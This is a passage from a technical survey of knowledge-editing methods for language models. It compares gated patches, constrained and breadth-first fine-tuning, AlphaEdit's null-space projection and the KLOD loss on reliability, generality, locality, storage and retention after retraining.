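| Two steps, starting with the edited fact | In which city was the British prime minister born? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Two steps, ending with the edited fact | Who is prime minister of the country whose capital is London? | 0% | 0% | 0% |

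The zeros mean that none of the three methods could use the new fact when a question depended on it indirectly. Editing methods generally have this weakness. According to Qin and colleagues, recent methods typically get over 90% of direct edits right but struggle to exceed 50% on ripple effects, even in the benchmark's simplest task. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds that performance declines as a question requires more intermediate steps.

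Gated patches can also fail because the gate stays shut. The question about the country whose capital is London doesn't mention the United Kingdom, so its hidden state may lie too far from the stored one to open the gate, and the model would then use the old fact. GRACE would get the question about the prime minister's birthplace wrong even if its gate opened, because the stored vector was trained to produce "Andy Burnham", not a city.

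The available scores don't show that patches are much worse than other methods in practice. On questions that required several steps, Jung and colleagues measured accuracies of 18.4% for GLIME, 7.9% for AlphaEdit, 6.0% for GRACE, 2.8% for WISE and 0.3% for FT-L.

Spreading an edit more widely can cause new errors. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found that edits more often changed facts that should have stayed the same when those facts were close to the edit inside the model. Related facts that were moderately close tended to update better, but very close ones could update worse when they needed different new answers. These findings are correlations and do not show that closeness caused the differences.

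RippleEdits provides little evidence about long runs of corrections. It tests one edit at a time, involves at most two steps, and doesn't check whether the model retains facts far from the edit.

### Storage and speed

Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size or speed. Patches add parameters, often more with every correction. After their longest runs, Huang and colleagues' BERT model was 1.4% larger and their BART model 4.5% larger. The BART increase corresponds to about 4,000 patches, or fewer than two per correction. The same number of patches would add about 0.4% to an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

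GRACE can save space by using one entry for several edits. It needed 137 entries for 1,000 ZsRE edits to the small T5 model, which added 0.35% to the model's parameters. In the biography test, where each correction was a different sentence, it needed 1,341 entries for 1,392 edits. WISE with a single merged matrix adds a fixed 0.64% however many edits it makes, but the edits compete for the same space.

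Storing a whole adapter for each edit takes far more space. In the LadderEdit study, 10,000 LoRA patches for Llama-3-8B took up 100.93 GB, about six times as much as the model itself at 16-bit precision. Yu and colleagues reduced this to 19.44 GB. Their method first compresses each patch, usually to rank one, and checks whether the edit still works, applies to paraphrases and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. If the patch fails, the method raises the rank until it passes. Rank one was enough for 81% of ZsRE edits and 76% of CounterFact edits. For another few percent of edits, the compressed patch passed the check even though the original had failed, perhaps because compression removed details specific to the wording used in training.

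Checking the gate adds time to every question. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that the small T5 model took 1.32 times as long to answer with GRACE as without it. The delay stayed about the same as the number of entries grew to roughly 4,500, because the computer can compare a hidden state with all the stored keys at once. Such a search should take up a smaller share of the answering time in a larger model. On Llama-2-7B, WISE added about 3% to the answering time with one merged matrix, and about 7% with several matrices after 3,000 edits.

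Editing time depends heavily on the setup. GRACE took half as long as fine-tuning on GPT2-XL (0.13 seconds against 0.26), but more than twice as long as FT-L in Jung and colleagues' tests (6.0 seconds against 2.6). Transformer-Patcher took 18.9 seconds per question-answering edit, or 12.4 seconds when Huang and colleagues cut its memory from 40,000 stored hidden states to 10,000.

Huang and colleagues recommend patches as a temporary measure. A developer would patch each mistake as it appears, later fine-tune the original model on all the mistakes, and then delete the patches. Deleting them would stop the model from growing, but fine-tuning would bring back the risk of harming the model's performance on other inputs, which the patches were meant to avoid.

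### Inspecting and removing patches

Despite these drawbacks, patches have the main advantage that a developer can inspect and delete each one separately. Undoing one edit in a fine-tuned model is much harder, because later edits have changed the same weights. Restoring an earlier copy of the model removes the bad edit but also every edit made after it.

Inspection can also help with security. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that someone could edit a model to produce more hate speech, and that such edits are hard to trace when they change the weights. A developer can check GRACE's entries one by one.

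How cleanly a single edit can be removed depends on the method. In GRACE's ZsRE test, each entry served about seven edits on average, so deleting an entry would undo every edit it served. Deleting an entry also doesn't restore a neighbouring entry's radius if that radius was reduced to make room for it. With WISE's merged matrix, a developer can discard all the edits together but can't simply remove one.

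Methods that store one patch per edit are better suited to removing edits. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) makes reversibility an explicit goal. Its method keeps the original weights frozen and trains LoRA modules, which a router selects by meaning.

### Training the model again after editing

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then trained them on commonsense reasoning questions. The table gives the success rate of 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after this training.

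| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |

Full fine-tuning erased most of the edits in Llama 2 but almost none in GPT-J, where LoRA erased more. Whether an edit survives therefore depends on the model and the fine-tuning method as well as the editing method.

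Edited facts also seem more fragile than facts a model learned in its original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and compared them with 100 facts the model already knew. After the edits, the model still gave the right answer for about 80% of the known facts, and four kinds of further training hardly changed that figure. The model generally retained the edited facts less well.

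Wen and Zhang protected the edits by choosing which layers to train. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts survived as well as other facts did. Edits survived least when they trained a small group of layers around the edited one. Cheng and colleagues are inconsistent about training only the unedited layers. They write in their abstract that it destroyed more edits than full fine-tuning, but in their introduction that it helps preserve them.

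Both studies tested only methods that change the model's weights, so they don't show how gated patches would fare. Retraining may well disrupt these patches, because a gate compares new hidden states with ones recorded before the retraining, and training the earlier layers changes the hidden states the model produces.

Suppose GRACE has stored the key (2, 1) with a radius of 0.5, and later training shifts every hidden state by (0.4, 0.4). The corrected question moves to (2.4, 1.4), which is 0.57 from the key, so the gate no longer opens and the old mistake returns. An unrelated question at (1.5, 0.5), which was outside the radius, moves to (1.9, 0.9), where it opens the gate and causes a new mistake.

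Training only the layers after the patch would leave the gate intact, but those layers might turn the stored value into a different answer. A safer approach is to run the corrected questions through the retrained model, record their new hidden states and train the values again. For Transformer-Patcher, the developer would also have to recompute the thousands of stored hidden states that keep its gates shut, which requires the original text. SERAC's gate avoids this problem because its classifier reads the question's text, not the main model's hidden states.

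## How local fine-tuning can be made

Most of the fine-tuning in those comparisons trained a model on one correction at a time, with little to protect its other answers, so some of the damage may come from how researchers ran the training. A developer can limit how much the weights change, penalise changed outputs, or train on the corrections in a different order. Changing the order has made fine-tuning far more reliable over long runs, but on its own it doesn't protect facts close to the edits.

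### Limiting how far the weights move

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues wanted a model to learn new facts while its average loss on all the other facts rose by no more than a small amount. Checking this during training would mean repeatedly running the model on every other fact, so they limited the weights instead:

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

In the preferred version of constrained fine-tuning, no single weight may move more than δ from its original value. After each gradient step, any weight that has moved further is set back to that limit. The reasoning is that outputs change smoothly with the weights, so a model close to the original should give similar answers.

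This was tested on BERT-Base, which had first been trained to recall 50.5% of a set of facts correctly. Training only the last layer then changed some of the facts.

| Training | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 changed facts, no limit | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 changed facts, with limit | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| 512 changed facts, with limit | 69.9% | 14.7% |

For 32 facts, the limit prevented most of the damage but lowered accuracy on the changed facts by about five points. It prevented much less of the damage when the model had 512 facts to learn, and training the first layer instead raised accuracy on the other facts to only 21.1%.

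If δ is very small, the model can't learn the new facts, and if it is very large, the limit has no effect. Zhu and colleagues chose the δ that gave the best average of accuracy on the changed facts and accuracy on the unchanged ones. This average gives 32 changed facts as much weight as the roughly 34,000 others, so a developer worried about side effects might choose a smaller δ.

A small weight change can produce a large output change because a layer adds up many products. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs of size 1 or −1, and every weight feeding one output moves up or down by 0.0005. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the signs of the inputs, the effects mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.03. If all the signs match, the output moves by about 2. Training tends to make them match for the corrected question, since a gradient step changes each weight in proportion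 to the input it multiplies. For an unrelated question whose inputs share 60% of those signs, the output still moves by about 0.4.

Another problem is that a weight limit contains no information about which directions other inputs use, although it can stop training from going further than it needs to. In the two-weight example, the gradient step added (0.4, 0.2), the shortest change that raises the output for (2, 1) by 1. It still gave the unrelated input (1, 1) 60% of the correction and (3, 0) 120%. Minimizing the largest change to either weight gives (0.33, 0.33) instead, and the two inputs then receive 67% and 100%.

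### Penalties on weights and outputs

EWC supplies some of that information by making important weights harder to move. It adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ′ − wᵢ)²

λ sets the penalty's strength, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, estimated from how sensitive the model's log-probabilities are to that weight. In the two-weight example, a sample containing only (3, 0) makes the first weight important and leaves the second free to change. EWC would therefore push the correction towards (0, 1), which leaves the output for (3, 0) unchanged.

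However, EWC treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for changes that cancel out. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output for the input (1, 1) unchanged and raises the output for (2, 1) by the desired amount. EWC penalises both changes and instead favours raising the weights by 0.4 and 0.2, which changes the output for (1, 1).

A KL penalty compares the outputs themselves, so training with one can find the cancelling solution. But that solution triples the correction at (3, 0), and the penalty detects this only if the sample includes a similar input. Protecting other answers also does little to preserve earlier corrections. Huang and colleagues' longest run lost most of them despite a KL penalty.

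Replay mixes old examples into the training data so that later steps can repair old answers that earlier steps damaged. Zhu and colleagues filled half of each batch with unchanged facts and kept the limit on the weights. With 512 changed facts, replay raised accuracy on the unchanged facts from 14.7% to 15.3% when they trained the last layer, but lowered it from 21.1% to 18.5% when they trained the first.

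The half-and-half mixture gives the changed facts weight far out of proportion to their number. When Zhu and colleagues instead drew examples at random from all the facts, the model learned only about half of the changes. Replay therefore involves its own trade-off, even for a developer who has all the old data.

Another option is to train only the weights that seem to matter least. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *LoKI*, estimate how much each row of a feed-forward layer's last matrix contributes to answers on MMLU, then train the rows that contribute least, taking the same number from every layer. They report that this preserved general capability better than other methods that train few parameters, with similar performance on the new task. They designed it for learning whole tasks. A row that contributes little to MMLU answers could still matter for facts MMLU doesn't cover.

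### Removing directions that other inputs use

Null-space projection removes the part of a weight change that would alter the layer's output for a stored set of inputs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds this step to methods that calculate weight changes directly. It runs about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and records the vectors that enter the layer to be edited. If K₀ is the matrix of these vectors, its null space consists of the directions orthogonal to all of them.

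A projection matrix P keeps only those directions. For any weight change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's outputs for all the stored inputs stay the same, however large Δ is. The method then chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K₁ holds the layer's inputs for the new edits, V₁ holds the desired outputs, and Kₚ holds the inputs for earlier edits. The first term makes the new edits work, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

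Suppose the only stored input in the two-weight example is (3, 0). Projection turns the gradient step (0.4, 0.2) into (0, 0.2), which the editor must multiply by five to get the full correction. If the editor also stores (1, 1), the stored inputs cover every direction, and no edit is possible.

Real models come close to this second case. In Llama 3 8B, the layer's input has 14,336 dimensions, and 100,000 varied inputs will use nearly all of them at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the stored inputs use it, is at most 0.01. This leaves room for edits but makes the guarantee approximate.

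After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 83.3% for fine-tuning. On the neighbourhood prompts, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 46.6%. The unedited model scored 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still lost more than 20 points. Its projection protects only the directions used by a random sample of Wikipedia facts, and that sample may contain few facts that resemble a given edit.

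In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers have a different structure. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

Suresh and Hariharan's results at 5,000 edits are harder to interpret. The success rate fell to 48–49% in all four models they tested, about what guessing between the two answers would give, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. More editing is unlikely to repair a damaged model, and they acknowledge that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation.

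### Training on all the corrections together

In September 2025, *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* argued that earlier studies had tested fine-tuning with an unsuitable schedule. They trained on each correction until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned, which the paper calls depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means the model goes through the whole set of examples several times and learns a little from each on every pass.

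Suppose a layer's output should rise by 1 for the input (2, 1) and fall by 1 for the input (1, 2). Depth-first training learns the first correction and then the second. When it learns the second, the output change for (2, 1) goes from 1 to −0.44, which undoes the first correction. If training keeps alternating between the two, the error on (2, 1) shrinks by 36% with each pass, and after ten passes the output change is 0.97. The weight change approaches (1, −1), which satisfies both corrections.

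Repeated passes protect the corrections but not the outputs for unrelated inputs. In this example, they eventually raise the output for the unrelated input (3, 0) by 3, whereas a single depth-first pass raises it by only 0.12. A schedule that makes edits more reliable can therefore also do more damage to unrelated outputs.

The researchers compared the schedules using FT-M, which fine-tunes part of one layer on the whole answer. They made 1,000 ZsRE edits, changed only the schedule, and still updated the weights after each example. Capability is the average score on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Each cell gives the depth-first result, then the breadth-first one.

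| Model | Reliability | Generality | Capability | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% → 99.7% | 67.2% → 91.8% | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% → 100% | 24.6% → 83.5% | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% → 99.8% | 34.6% → 77.6% | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |

Almost every edit now worked, and far more of them carried over to paraphrases. All three models still lost much of their general capability, and Mistral lost slightly more than before.

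The researchers also split the 1,000 edits for Llama into five groups and tracked them during training. At the end of depth-first training, the first group's success rate was 51% and the last group's was 96%. With breadth-first training, every group finished between 97% and 99%. This is direct evidence that later edits overwrote earlier ones in depth-first training.

Even with the new schedule, FT-L still scored near zero on all three models because it trained only on the last token of each answer. Any earlier comparison that used this implementation was therefore based on a particularly weak form of fine-tuning.

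### Larger batches and a better layer

The remaining loss of capability came partly from updating the weights after every example. A mini-batch instead averages the gradients of several examples before each update. Larger batches greatly improved FT-M's capability score but slightly reduced its generality.

The researchers then searched for the best place to train. For Llama-3-8B, they tried five choices of weights in each of 32 layers, for a total of 160 runs with 1,000 edits each. Nearly all the runs gave almost perfect reliability, so a model can apparently learn a correction almost anywhere. Training early layers gave the best generality, while training later layers preserved capability better, especially when the researchers trained only one matrix of the feed-forward part.

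LocFT-BF combines repeated passes, mini-batches and a chosen location. The location is the last feed-forward matrix in layer 22, chosen with capability as the priority. The next table shows results on Llama-3-8B after 3,000 ZsRE edits, scored on the model's freely written answers. RLEdit uses a second network to produce weight changes.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Capability | Seconds per edit |
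|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| WISE | 4.2% | 3.5% | not reported | 14.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 | 0.6 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.3 |

LocFT-BF's reliability was at least 98.8% in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. WISE's reliability varied but never exceeded 38.1%. Overlong answers alone probably don't explain its low scores, because the researchers trained every method to stop after the answer.

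The search for a layer used three of the five benchmarks that make up the final capability score, so LocFT-BF's score may be slightly inflated. But the method also worked on the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where the researchers picked a layer by a simple rule instead of searching. After 100,000 ZsRE edits, reliability was 99.8%, generality was 57.6%, and capability was 62.5, compared with 64.8 before editing.

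Training only a small part of the model mattered more for some models than others. Fine-tuning all the weights on the 3,000 ZsRE edits reduced capability to 40.4 in Llama and 16.1 in Mistral, but Qwen scored 59.1, slightly above its original score. Full fine-tuning generalised better than LocFT-BF in all three models.

### The cost of returning to old edits

Breadth-first training requires the developer to keep all past corrections and retrain on them. In the 3,000-edit test, LocFT-BF received all the edits in advance, while a deployed model's mistakes appear over time. With a gated patch, the developer can correct a new mistake without revisiting the others.

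*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* proposes two ways to handle a stream of edits. A developer can add each new correction to the stored set of corrections and retrain on the whole set immediately, or collect several first. At 0.27 seconds per edit, training once on 3,000 corrections takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on the growing set after every correction would take about 14 days, compared with about three and a half hours if done after every 100. Collecting corrections before retraining is therefore more practical, provided that users can tolerate some mistakes in the meantime.

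A developer who keeps the corrections can also remove one that turns out to be wrong and train the original model again on the rest. This is slower than deleting a patch but leaves no trace of the bad edit in the weights.

The main comparison also leaves out GRACE and Transformer-Patcher, and it gives no capability score for WISE. It is strong evidence that fine-tuning can learn thousands of corrections more reliably than WISE, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning does less damage than a gated patch.

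### Training on varied prompts

LocFT-BF's generality was uneven. On CounterFact it was 33.2% for Llama-3-8B and only 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers attribute this to CounterFact's generality test, which puts irrelevant text in front of the original prompt instead of rewording it. In one example, an unrelated name comes before a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays.

Data augmentation can improve generality. AlphaEdit and MEMIT already train on each prompt with random text in front, so the researchers gave LocFT-BF five such versions of every edit. Generality rose to 50.9% for Llama and 44.9% for Qwen, with almost no change in reliability or capability. This makes the comparison with AlphaEdit and MEMIT fairer, but it trains the model on the same kind of distraction that the test uses. The model would need separate training examples to handle real paraphrases.

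Small details of the training also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the experiment in LlamaFactory, a common fine-tuning library, without the extra prompts. Generality on CounterFact was 71.5% for Llama and 41.8% for Qwen. They suggest these results may be partly due to the library averaging the loss over tokens instead of whole examples.

Other work also finds that protecting a model's abilities doesn't guarantee that edits will carry over to paraphrases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. After 500 CounterFact edits with restrained fine-tuning, the model's average score on six general tasks was 76.2, compared with 76.3 before. However, edits made with targeted editing carried over to paraphrases much better than those made with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has more encouraging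 results on longer texts, where *AnyEdit++* (2026) reports strong performance from the fine-tuning method FT-UKE.

### Damage to neighbouring facts

LocFT-BF's developers measured capability instead of locality because they considered it a more direct and rigorous test of side effects. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) reran LocFT-BF in *KLOD*, which is named after their own fine-tuning method, and measured how often the edited model's most likely tokens matched the original's. They made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and scored them with teacher forcing.

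| Dataset | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Unedited model | – | – | 100% | 62.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| | LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| | KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 83.4% | 74.8% | 36.1% | 35.3 |
| | LocFT-BF | 99.9% | 89.2% | 51.2% | 62.1 |
| | KLOD | 99.9% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 61.4 |

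The rerun confirms that LocFT-BF is highly reliable. On ZsRE, it also left capability at its original level, but about half of the tokens in its answers to unrelated questions changed. On CounterFact, whose locality prompts ask about similar subjects, almost all of the tokens changed. Some of these changes may be harmless differences in wording, but the results show that a model can lose much of its locality while its capability score stays steady.

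On CounterFact, the original study found almost no loss of capability, while Jeong and colleagues found a 20-point drop using the official code and published settings. The unedited model's score also differed, so the two evaluations weren't identical, but the reason for the gap in capability loss is unclear.

### Fine-tuning without disturbing the alternatives

KLOD keeps the repeated passes, mini-batches and single trained matrix of LocFT-BF but changes the loss. Jeong and colleagues point out that the usual loss, −log p, rewards the model for making the desired answer more likely but doesn't control how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. It also keeps increasing the desired answer's probability after it is already high enough.

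Their loss has three parts. The first raises the desired token's probability p only until it reaches a threshold α, normally 85%:

max(0, log[α/(1 − α)] − log[p/(1 − p)])

The second part is a KL penalty on the other answers. It removes the desired token from both models' predictions, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compares the two. Suppose the original model gives "Starmer" 90%, "Burnham" 1%, "Sunak" 6% and everything else 3%, and the edit should raise "Burnham" to 85%. The penalty is zero if the remaining 15% is split in the old proportions, with 13.6% for "Starmer", 0.9% for "Sunak" and 0.5% for the rest. An ordinary KL penalty would also penalize the increase in "Burnham" that the edit is meant to produce.

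The third part is a KL penalty on the model's predictions within the question. All three parts use only the text of the edits, so KLOD doesn't need a stored sample of unrelated inputs.

Jeong and colleagues removed the parts in turn to see which ones mattered on CounterFact:

| Version | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| No penalty within the question | 52.1% | 41.3% |
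| No penalty on the other answers | 52.7% | 9.2% |
| Neither penalty | 61.7% | 2.0% |

Without either penalty, KLOD still stops at the threshold, but its locality is barely above LocFT-BF's 1.9%, so stopping early contributes little by itself. Most of the gain on CounterFact comes from preserving the balance among the other answers. On ZsRE, the two penalties help about equally.

On CounterFact, the penalty on the other answers helped most when the original model had given the new answer a very low probability. It added 45.7 points of locality for the quarter of edits with the least likely new answers and 33.3 points for the quarter with the most likely. ZsRE showed no such pattern, but the CounterFact result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that surprising texts cause more priming.

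KLOD still involves a trade-off between generality and locality. Raising the threshold to almost 100% increased generality on CounterFact from 47.4% to 62.4% but reduced locality from 44.8% to 19.5%. Both figures were still better than LocFT-BF's, so the loss function improves the trade-off without removing it. After 150,000 ZsRE edits, KLOD's reliability was about 90% and its locality was around 60%, compared with roughly 30% locality for LocFT-BF.

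These are large improvements for fine-tuning, but even in the main test, more than half of the tokens on CounterFact's locality prompts changed. The comparison includes no gated patches, so it doesn't show how KLOD's locality compares with theirs.

### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test the same type of fact about other subjects, while most of the tests in *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cover other types of fact about the same subject. After an edit that changes the location of the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, for example, the model should still give four years as the interval between Games.

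FiNE identifies the feed-forward neurons that contribute most to the old answer and trains changes to those neurons' values. It also penalises changed predictions within the question, much as KLOD does. On one of the FiNE paper's locality tests with GPT-J, FiNE scored 84.2%, compared with 37.4% for ROME, 25.7% for LoRA and 4.4% for plain fine-tuning. ROME had done well on similar subjects in Yao and colleagues' test, so a method can protect one kind of neighbouring fact and damage another.

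Opinions may be harder to isolate than facts. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested FT-M, LoRA and AdaLoRA on editing opinions. These methods changed the opinions only superficially, yet the edits spilled over considerably to other figures and issues.
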